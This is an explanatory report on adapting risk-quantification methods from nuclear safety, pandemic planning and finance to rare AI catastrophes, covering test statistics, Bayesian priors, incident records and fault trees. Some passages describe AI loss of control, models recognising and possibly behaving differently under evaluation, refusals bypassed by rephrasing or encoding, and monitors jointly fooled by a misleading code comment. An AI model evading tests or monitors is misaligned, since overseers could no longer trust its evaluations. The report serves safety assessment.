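# Quantifying rare AI catastrophes with methods from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and financial regulation

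## What a risk estimate contains

Quantitative risk assessment estimates how likely harmful events are and how much harm they would do. This is hardest for disasters that have happened rarely or never. Nuclear engineers, pandemic planners and financial regulators have worked on such cases for decades, and researchers are now adapting their methods to artificial intelligence (AI). Part of the demand comes from law. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to use "state of the art" methods to estimate "systemic risk", which in EU AI law means large-scale harm from those models. The Code does not define these methods, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists have reached no consensus on what they are.

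### Three questions

The definition of risk that nuclear analysts use most comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They describe a risk analysis as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it happened. They define risk as the whole list of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), one for each scenario, where *s* describes the scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* measures the damage.

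A scenario on such a list stands for a category of events. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes, each causing slightly different damage. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same accident twice. The list should also contain all the important scenarios. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to the National Research Council's report on the Fukushima accident, includes this condition in the definition.

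Kaplan and Garrick also separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, while a risk includes the chance that the danger turns into harm. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. In AI, a test showing that a model can write malicious software identifies a hazard. To estimate the risk, an analyst must also know who can use the model, what they would attack and which defences could stop them.

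### Frequency and probability

"How likely" can mean two things. One is a frequency, which is how often something actually happens over many trials or years of operation. For example, emergency diesel generators power a reactor's safety equipment when the grid fails. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists 214 generator failures in 75,452 trials across the industry, or about 1 in 350.

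Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of belief. It can therefore apply to an event that will happen once or not at all, such as the success of a particular mission to Mars, an example from *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997). To give such numbers a fixed meaning, Kaplan and Garrick imagine a blindfolded person about to draw a coupon from a basket of 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence that person would have in drawing a number no higher than 632. Someone who assigns 0.632 to a horse winning tomorrow has therefore said exactly how confident they are, even though the race can't be run a thousand times. Kaplan and Garrick consider probability the tool for reasoning when data are scarce.

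Probabilities of this kind depend on what a person knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. This is an ideal, and in practice specialists with the same limited evidence often arrive at very different probabilities.

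Analysts usually combine the two ideas by treating the frequency as a real but unknown number and spreading their belief over its possible values, a format called "probability of frequency". The same NRC lecture lists 3 failures in 713 trials for explosive valves, which use a small charge to open. That is about 1 in 240, not far from the generators' rate. But a standard 95% interval for the valves runs from about 1 in 1,150 to 1 in 80, while the interval for the generators runs only from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 310. The two averages alone would not show that the valves' failure rate is much less certain.

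### Randomness and lack of knowledge

NRC guidance distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in risk assessment. Aleatory uncertainty comes from the randomness of events, and further study cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, illustrates both with a die. If the die is known to be balanced, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the outcome of the throw is unknown. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities are also unknown.

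The distinction matters most where many copies of one thing are in use. Suppose a company runs 100 identical machines, and two analysts both put the chance that any given machine fails this year at 1%. The first has long records showing that the machines fail independently at that rate. The second has no records, but sees a 10% chance of a design flaw that would give every machine a 10% chance of failing this year, and a 90% chance that the design is sound and none will fail. Both expect one failure on average, but the first puts the chance of at least one failure at 63% and can almost rule out ten, while the second sees a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of about ten. Copies of an AI model also share a design, so uncertainty about that design creates a risk that many copies will fail together.

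The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly the modeller's choice. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. For example, the growth of a crack in a weld depends on the metal's copper content and the shape of the flaw. An analyst can treat both as chance when asking about a randomly chosen weld, but could in principle measure them in a particular one.

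The NRC guidance further divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty is about the value of a number in the model, model uncertainty is about which model is right, and completeness uncertainty is about what the analysis has left out. More trials of the explosive valves would reduce only the parameter uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues observe that, for catastrophic AI risks, experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters.

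### Expected loss and the exceedance curve

The simplest summary of a risk is its expected loss, which is each scenario's probability times its damage, added up across all scenarios. The table below shows this calculation for two invented chemical plants, each with at most one accident a year.

| Plant | Loss ($ million) | Yearly probability | Probability × loss ($ million) | Yearly probability of a loss this large or larger |
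|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 2 | 25% |
| A | 50 | 4% | 2 | 5% |
| A | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| B | 10 | 10% | 1 | 11.1% |
| B | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1.1% |
| B | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Both plants have an expected loss of $5 million a year, but the last column, which adds the probabilities from the worst scenario upwards, shows how different they are. These sums are the points on an exceedance curve, which plots the yearly probability that losses will exceed a given size (vertical axis) against that size (horizontal axis).

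Plant A's curve starts at 25%, the chance of any loss at all in a year. It drops to 5% at $10 million, to 1% at $50 million and to zero at $100 million. Plant B's curve starts lower, at 11.1%, and falls to 1.1% at $10 million. The two curves cross at $50 million, and B's is higher from there on. It drops to 0.1% at $100 million and stays at that level up to $3 billion. Real accidents come in every size, so analysts usually smooth the steps into a continuous line. They also tend to plot both axes on logarithmic scales, where each mark is ten times the one before, so that small and very large losses fit on one chart.

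An insurer with $500 million in reserve could pay for any single accident at plant A, but at plant B it faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin every year. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. They prefer "probability *and* consequence" and define risk as the whole curve. Paté-Cornell similarly argues that the expected loss may be enough for a decision-maker who cares only about averages, but a risk-averse one gives the extremes more weight. Plant B's expected loss is also hard to estimate from experience. About nine times in ten, a century of records would contain no $3 billion accident, and an observer relying on those records would tend to put the expected loss near $2 million.

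A single curve still does not show how sure the analyst is of it, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. The analyst is 90% sure, for example, that the true frequency of a $100 million loss is no higher than the frequency shown on the 90% curve.

Plant B gives a first idea of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are common enough to dominate the average. Its worst scenario accounts for fewer than 1 in 100 of its accidents but 60% of its expected loss. In a true heavy tail, larger and rarer losses keep adding substantially to the average across a wide range of sizes. A common model is the power law, in which the probability of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α for large *x*. When α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, so losses between $10 million and $100 million add as much to the average as losses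 between $100 million and $1 billion. When α is below 1, each larger band adds more than the one before, and the average depends almost entirely on the size of the largest possible loss. Human heights have a light tail. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, and no single measurement can change the average of a large sample very much.

Epidemic deaths seem to follow a heavy-tailed distribution. In a forum post, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) estimates that 94% of expected epidemic deaths come from epidemics that kill at least 0.1% of the world's population in a year.

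### What three fields estimate

Nuclear analysts estimate how often a reactor core will suffer damage, how much radioactive material would then escape, and how many deaths, injuries and economic losses would follow. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a 2016 background paper, the results become less precise at each stage, because escaping steam and shifting winds are harder to predict than pumps. Analysts have plenty of data on pumps, valves and generators but little on accidents. When the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) appeared, commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". Earlier estimates had differed widely. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes one from the mid-1960s that allowed a major accident as often as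 once in 500 years of operation, and another from the same period that put the yearly chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 1975 study instead broke accidents into steps with event trees and fault trees, diagrams that trace how component failures combine, and used component data for the steps. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, had recorded 20,551 reactor-years of operation by January 2026, and the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a page from an industry body, counts only three significant accidents in that history. A rate based on so few events changes greatly with the period chosen, as Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* points out, and reactors and their regulation also changed over those years.

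Pandemic planners estimate the yearly chance of outbreaks of each severity, usually measured in deaths. Historical records contain only a handful of very large outbreaks, caused by different pathogens in populations with different medicine and travel. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) simulated outbreaks by computer and put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 2 to 3% a year, higher than the once-a-century rate that 1918 and 2020 might suggest. If that chance stays constant, the chance of at least one over thirty years is between 45% and 60%. They also estimate that respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, a figure that combines many quiet years with a few terrible ones. They stress that estimates from heavy-tailed distributions are very uncertain. The Center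 for Global Development, the think tank that published the work, argues that governments should plan for epidemics using frequency and severity, as they already do for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Financial regulators estimate how much a bank could lose in a bad period and how much capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) it needs to survive. Paté-Cornell compares the failure of a company to that of a building: an earthquake can exceed what the structure can bear, and debts can exceed a company's assets. Regulators also worry about systemic risk, which in finance means the risk that the whole system fails rather than a single member. Markets produce new prices for thousands of assets every trading day, but most of those prices come from calm periods. Banking crises are few, and during a crisis assets that normally move separately can fall together. Banks also change what they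 hold, so past losses may be a poor guide to present exposure. Regulators therefore look at rare, large losses with measures such as expected shortfall (the average loss in, for example, the worst 5% of outcomes), and make banks calculate how they would fare in an imagined crisis.

### The AI failures at issue

Researchers apply these methods to three groups of AI catastrophes. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Researchers often estimate uplift here, which is how much the system increases a person's ability to cause harm. In loss of control, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop or correct them. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological,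 radiological or nuclear attacks, and on some forms of loss of control. The third group is the simultaneous failure of many systems. Banks, hospitals and software companies may all build on the same model, so a flaw, a faulty update or a successful attack could affect them all at once.

No long accident record exists for any of the three. Jackson and colleagues add that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method of listing accident scenarios and combining the probabilities of their steps, assumes that analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance. This is much harder for large language models, the text-generating systems behind current AI agents, than for reactors. The models work in open-ended settings, reach their outputs by processes that people cannot easily inspect, and can make errors that look like correct answers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025)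 also lists inscrutability and the ability to adapt to new contexts among the obstacles, and argues that the analysis must cover harm to society as well as technical failure. All three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions, starting with what can go wrong, are therefore harder to answer for AI than for a reactor.

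## Where counting past failures stops working

Analysts usually estimate the probability of common accidents from frequency data, which are counts of past failures divided by the exposure in which they occurred. For example, someone might conclude from the nuclear industry's record of emergency diesel generators that a particular generator has a 1-in-350 chance of failing tonight. This conclusion assumes that the generator is comparable to those in the record, that the failure rate is stable, that the record is complete, and that it contains enough cases to estimate the rate precisely. These assumptions are reasonable for diesel generators but doubtful for AI catastrophes, and collecting more data of the same kind helps only with the last.

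### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all *n* tests pass, analysts conventionally rule out any *p* that would have made this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining *p*, called the 95% upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing software that learns by trial and error, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, where 45 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%. At 95% confidence, the same claim requires 59 tests.

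A developer that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate no higher than about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system a billion times, a rate at that limit would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to tell. To lower the limit to one expected failure per billion uses, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 per billion.

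The same arithmetic applies to years. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no AI system has killed a million people since. If each year counts as one independent trial, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the annual probability of such a catastrophe. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but four years without a catastrophe do very little to rule it out.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight published test suites for language models. Most consist of requests that a safe model should refuse. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that an unsafe model passes without giving any harmful answers.

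| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to push the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Kaur also asks how much a test result should sway someone who is unsure whether a model has a given harm rate or half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean run, meaning 520 prompts with no harmful answers, favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is 1.3. At 1 in 100,000, a clean run provides practically no evidence for either rate, while a single harmful answer would still favour the higher one by a factor of almost two.

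These figures assume independent tests, but real prompts often come in families that share a template. If each family has 25 prompts and the answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the number of tests by 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 150. Similarly, an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

Better tests can partly make up for small numbers. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But the testers must know both percentages, and to measure the first they need a model that they already know to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often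 their tests catch them.

### The limits of reliability testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Software that controls an aircraft must typically have a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) calculates what it would take to confirm this by running the software. A failure probability of 1 in a billion per ten-hour flight means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would be far too few for a precise estimate.

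Butler and Finelli considered two shortcuts. In the first, engineers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one earlier experiment, five rounds of fixes cut a program's failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after about 17 fixes. But the last bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed.

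The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose that each version fails once in a million runs and that the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to make the same mistakes, that could happen as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence at this level without the impossibly long tests that the voting was meant to avoid.

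Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They showed that if an assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees a system run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only 50%. For the developer with 10,000 clean tests, that means an even chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 uses, and about a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting through a billion uses without a failure.

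In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. But they objected to engineers citing them for a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Doubt then shifts to the test itself, such as whether it reliably marks answers right or wrong.

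AI developers can accumulate test hours quickly because copies of a model are cheap. Ten million copies running at once would accumulate 10 billion hours in six weeks. People cannot read that much output, so another model would have to grade it. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* hours with no observed failures doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If the grader never catches a certain type of failure, the test puts no bound on how often that type occurs.

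### Adding prior evidence

The "95% confidence" in the rule of three means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the system's failure rate is 95% likely to be below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which combines the test results with a prior probability based on other evidence.

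An assessor's prior confidence can greatly change how much testing self-driving cars need. A RAND Corporation study used the classical method to calculate how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats the calculation for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans. Such confidence might come from a backup system that stops the car and is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. This requires multiplying the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who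 starts at 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the odds must increase by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

Both calculations use conservative Bayesian inference. A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify one. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the belief that the evidence supports, and the method chooses the rest of the prior to be as unfavourable to the claim as possible. In this example, it assumes that if the cars are not 100 times safer than humans, they are only just worse than humans, which is the hardest case for a clean record to rule out.

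The method reduces the testing needed only when the prior evidence is good. Zhao and colleagues use an example with a simpler backup because, they point out, engineers cannot yet prove the designs of machine-learning systems correct. Language models that answer open-ended requests rarely have a backup that covers every dangerous output. Without such support, a developer that starts at 90% confidence is relying on optimism in place of the missing tests. The prior evidence also limits what testing can show. If it is about cars 100 times safer than humans, no number of failure-free miles will support a claim that they are 1,000 times safer.

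### Which cases are comparable

To use frequency data, an analyst must choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their failure rate to apply. The logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics apply to an Englishman with tuberculosis, but one suggests he should go and the other suggests he should not. Data on English people with tuberculosis would resolve the conflict, but each detail added to the reference class leaves fewer cases to count.

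Choosing a reference class is especially difficult when forecasting loss of control over AI. None of the millions of software releases so far has ended in human extinction, but many species have gone extinct after encountering a more capable competitor. Analysts may object to the first class because software has never pursued goals of its own, and to the second because AI systems did not evolve to compete. The closest class, AI systems as capable as the ones at issue, has few members and only months of history. Counting cases cannot determine which class to use, so analysts have to argue about which features matter.

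Test prompts may also not be comparable to real use. Kaur used standard measures of text similarity to compare the prompts in AdvBench and another test suite with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Kaur cautions that the real requests were ordinary ones, and that the suites may be closer to what attackers send, for which no large public collection exists. Still, a test with no failures limits only the failure rate on the kind of prompts tested, and applying that limit to real use requires a further assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that its own statistical bounds on whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

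A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models transcripts from a collection of 746 and asked whether each came from a test or real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

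The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing models' written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. It also cites work suggesting that models which learned about evaluations in training may act more safely even if they never mention a test. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model made such remarks often enough to make the evaluator's tests unreliable.

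Test results are weaker evidence even if a model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real use. Only the other 1,000 tests are then informative, and the testers may not know which ones they are. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

### Rates that change

A failure rate describes a particular system in particular conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. AI developers release new models every few months, and often change a model's instructions or tools in between.

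Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a car's record carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed. The new version can need more miles than the old one because the strong prior evidence was about the old version, and the assessor's only prior belief about the new one is that it is probably no worse. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

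A language model's clean record may also be due to a lack of ability. A model that cannot write working attack software will never cause a serious cyberattack, even if it tries, so its record can't be used to predict how often a more capable successor will cause one. Jackson and colleagues note that improvements in capability can suddenly change the probabilities of harm. Butler and Finelli saw that a changing failure rate makes testing even harder, because the tester must estimate a separate rate for each point in time.

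Misuse differs from a pump failure because attackers look for ways to cause it and adapt when they are blocked. They can rephrase a request until the model complies. People have bypassed models' refusals by, for example, putting a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it. Suppose a model refuses 9,999 out of 10,000 phrasings of a dangerous request. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for someone who picks a phrasing at random, but 100% for someone who knows the one that works, and that person can publish it. The developer may then block that phrasing, which leads attackers to look for another. The average failure rate over such a period does not predict the next month's rate very well.

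### What incident records miss

Regulators require nuclear operators to report many kinds of failure, whereas the main public collections of AI incidents depend heavily on news stories. For example, most of the reports that people submit to the AI Incident Database come from the press. Such collections are useful for finding out what can go wrong, since one well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, but they are much less useful for estimating rates.

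The most basic gap in the incident collections is exposure, meaning the number of times AI is used. Without it, a count of incidents cannbe converted into a frequency. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate per use falls by a third, even though the count alone would suggest that AI had become more dangerous.

The count itself is unreliable. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised the problem of selective reporting, including by developers who publicise successes and not failures. Many incident records omit which AI tools or abilities were involved. It is also hard to tell how much of an incident is due to AI and how much to the people using it. In cybersecurity, the standard public lists of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage differ widely between sources.

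Statisticians can sometimes estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two lists. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, then the first list includes half of the cases on the second. If it also includes half of all cases, the total is about 200. But this works only if the lists are independent. Lists drawn from the same newspapers will overlap heavily, so the method will underestimate how many cases are missing from both.

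A correct count of failures can still mislead if it leaves out what kind they were. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. Their illustrative log records two needless interventions and two missed dangers in 50,000 decisions. A coarser log would record only four failures. They found that an assessor who makes cautious assumptions to allow for the missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Many AI incident reports contain even less detail than the coarser log.

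The baseline for comparison is also disappearing. To estimate how much AI adds to the rate of cyberattacks, an analyst needs to know the rate without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that rate to become harder to observe as attackers use AI in ways outsiders cannot see. Researchers may then have to measure the difference in experiments, by giving only some volunteers an AI system.

New disclosures can greatly change an assessment when the record is thin. In a 2026 report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

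### Disasters that leave no observers

Historical records cannot include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to keep them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss the consequences in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Suppose a catastrophe strikes a planet in some period with probability *P*, and its inhabitants survive it with probability *Q*. Among planets that still have inhabitants afterwards, the share with the catastrophe in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, that share is about 9%. Inhabitants who used it as their estimate of the risk would put the risk at less than a fifth of its true value. If *Q* is zero, inhabitants will never find such a catastrophe in their past, however large *P* is.

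Critics reply that survival is itself evidence. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas denies that these unobservable histories bias estimates based on the historical record. Suppose that the risk of extinction is either 50% or 1% per century. A population would have a 12.5% chance of surviving three centuries at the higher risk and a 97% chance at the lower one. An outsider who found the population alive would therefore shift the odds towards the lower risk by a factor of about eight. The two sides disagree about whether the population itself may do the same. One side holds that it may not, because it could not have observed anything else. The other side can cite the philosopher John Leslie's thought experiment about a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but can still reasonably suspect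 that the marksmen missed on purpose.

The critics' argument seems stronger for a simple record of survival, because an observer who ignores that record discards a fact that is much more probable under one hypothesis than the other. The dispute currently makes little practical difference for AI. A few years of survival are weak evidence on either view, as the 53% bound showed, and many of these catastrophes, such as an attack that kills a million people, would leave billions of people alive to record them.

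### Where frequencies work

Counting works for AI failures that are common and easy to recognise, as long as the system and its use stay the same. Suppose a hospital uses one version of a transcription system for 20,000 dictations a month. Staff check a random 1,000 and find serious errors in 20. The estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.1%, so the hospital should expect between about 250 and 610 faulty transcripts a month. The sample is comparable to the rest of the transcripts because it comes from actual use, and the random checks find errors without waiting for complaints. When the supplier updates the system, staff can check another 1,000 to get a new estimate.

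The same holds for customer-service systems that wrongly refuse ordinary requests and for coding assistants whose programs fail automatic checks. Safety tests of language models can also produce usable rates for common harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined are large enough to keep the chance of passing an unsafe model below 5%. Self-driving vehicles on farms or industrial sites may not need to be nearly as reliable as those on public roads, and Zhao and colleagues use an example target of one failure per 1,000 miles for them. With strong prior evidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support that target, while the classical method needs two to three times as many.

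Some steps on the way to a catastrophe are also common enough to count. Developers can plant thousands of harmful actions in an AI agent's work and record how many a monitoring system misses, or have a model attempt one stage of a cyberattack hundreds of times. Developers need to measure these rates again whenever the model or the defences change, but the rates are ordinary frequencies, even when the catastrophe itself has never happened.

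## Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. In the NRC report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) trace the method to a 1967 proposal by the British engineer F. R. Farmer. Farmer suggested analysing a wide range of accidents and their probabilities instead of sorting accidents into "credible" and "incredible" ones.

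### From a trigger to an accident

The analysis starts with an initiating event, a disturbance that the plant has to respond to, such as a burst pipe, a fire or the loss of grid power. An event tree then lists the safety systems in the order they should respond, and splits at each one into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Each route through the tree is one accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the route, given the events before it.

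Suppose a reactor loses grid power 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years on average. Two emergency generators should then start. If neither does, engineers have a few hours to restore grid power before the core overheats. Suppose they fail 1 time in 10. The yearly frequency of core damage by this route is then 0.05 × 0.1 × the probability that both generators fail.

That last probability comes from a fault tree, which runs backward from a failure to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. Here the top event, "no emergency power", has an AND gate below it, because both generators must fail. Each generator has an OR gate with three causes. The generator may not start (3 in 1,000, close to the industry record of 1 in 350), its cooling pump may fail (say 1 in 1,000), or the battery that starts both generators may be dead (say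 1 in 10,000). The analyst keeps breaking down causes until they reach failures for which data exist.

When causes are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate gives 1 minus the chance that none of them occurs, which is close to the sum when the probabilities are small. The same battery appears under both generators, so their failures are not independent. Applying these rules one gate at a time would give each generator a failure probability of 0.0041 and multiply the two, for an incorrect result of about 1 in 59,000.

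Analysts avoid the mistake by listing the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. This example has five. One is a dead battery alone, with a probability of 100 in a million. The other four are pairs: both generators fail to start (9 in a million), one generator fails to start and the other's pump fails (two combinations, at 3 in a million each), or both pumps fail (1 in a million). The total is 116 in a million, or about 1 in 8,600, which is seven times the gate-by-gate answer. The battery accounts for 86% of the total, so adding a second battery would reduce the risk far more than adding a third generator.

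The whole sequence is therefore expected about once in 1.7 million reactor-years. No one could have observed this rate, because the world's reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years in total. A full PRA contains thousands of sequences, and their frequencies add up to the core damage frequency, the average number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year.

### Failures with a shared cause

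The battery was easy to see on the diagram, but many shared causes are not. A mechanic may make the same mistake on every pump, or a flood may reach every generator. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts a 1966 estimate by General Electric that its reactors had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure, because three major subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. Multiplying the three chances together assumes that the subsystems never fail for the same reason. Raju also describes how the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the Fukushima plant's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had an independent 1-in-10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing exactly 12 in one year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

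Analysts allow for such common-cause failures with an extra term. In the simplest version, the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables all the similar safeguards too. If two safeguards each fail with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is approximately

((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*.

The first part covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared causes.

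Suppose a company's AI agents issue 20 commands a year that would wipe a customer database. Two monitoring models check every command, and each misses 1 harmful command in 100. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss the same harmful command 1 time in 10,000. But the monitors may run on the same underlying model, so that one misleading comment in the code causes both to miss a command. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, that cause alone makes both miss 1 harmful command in 1,000. Adding the chance that both miss a command independently (0.009² = 0.000081) gives 0.00108, or about 1 in 925. The table follows the 20 commands through an event tree that ends with a backup, which fails 1 time in 20.

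| Outcome | Times per year, independent misses | Times per year, a tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor stops the command | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| First misses it, second stops it | 0.198 | 0.178 |
| Both miss it, backup restores the data | 0.0019 | 0.0205 |
| Both miss it and the backup fails | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

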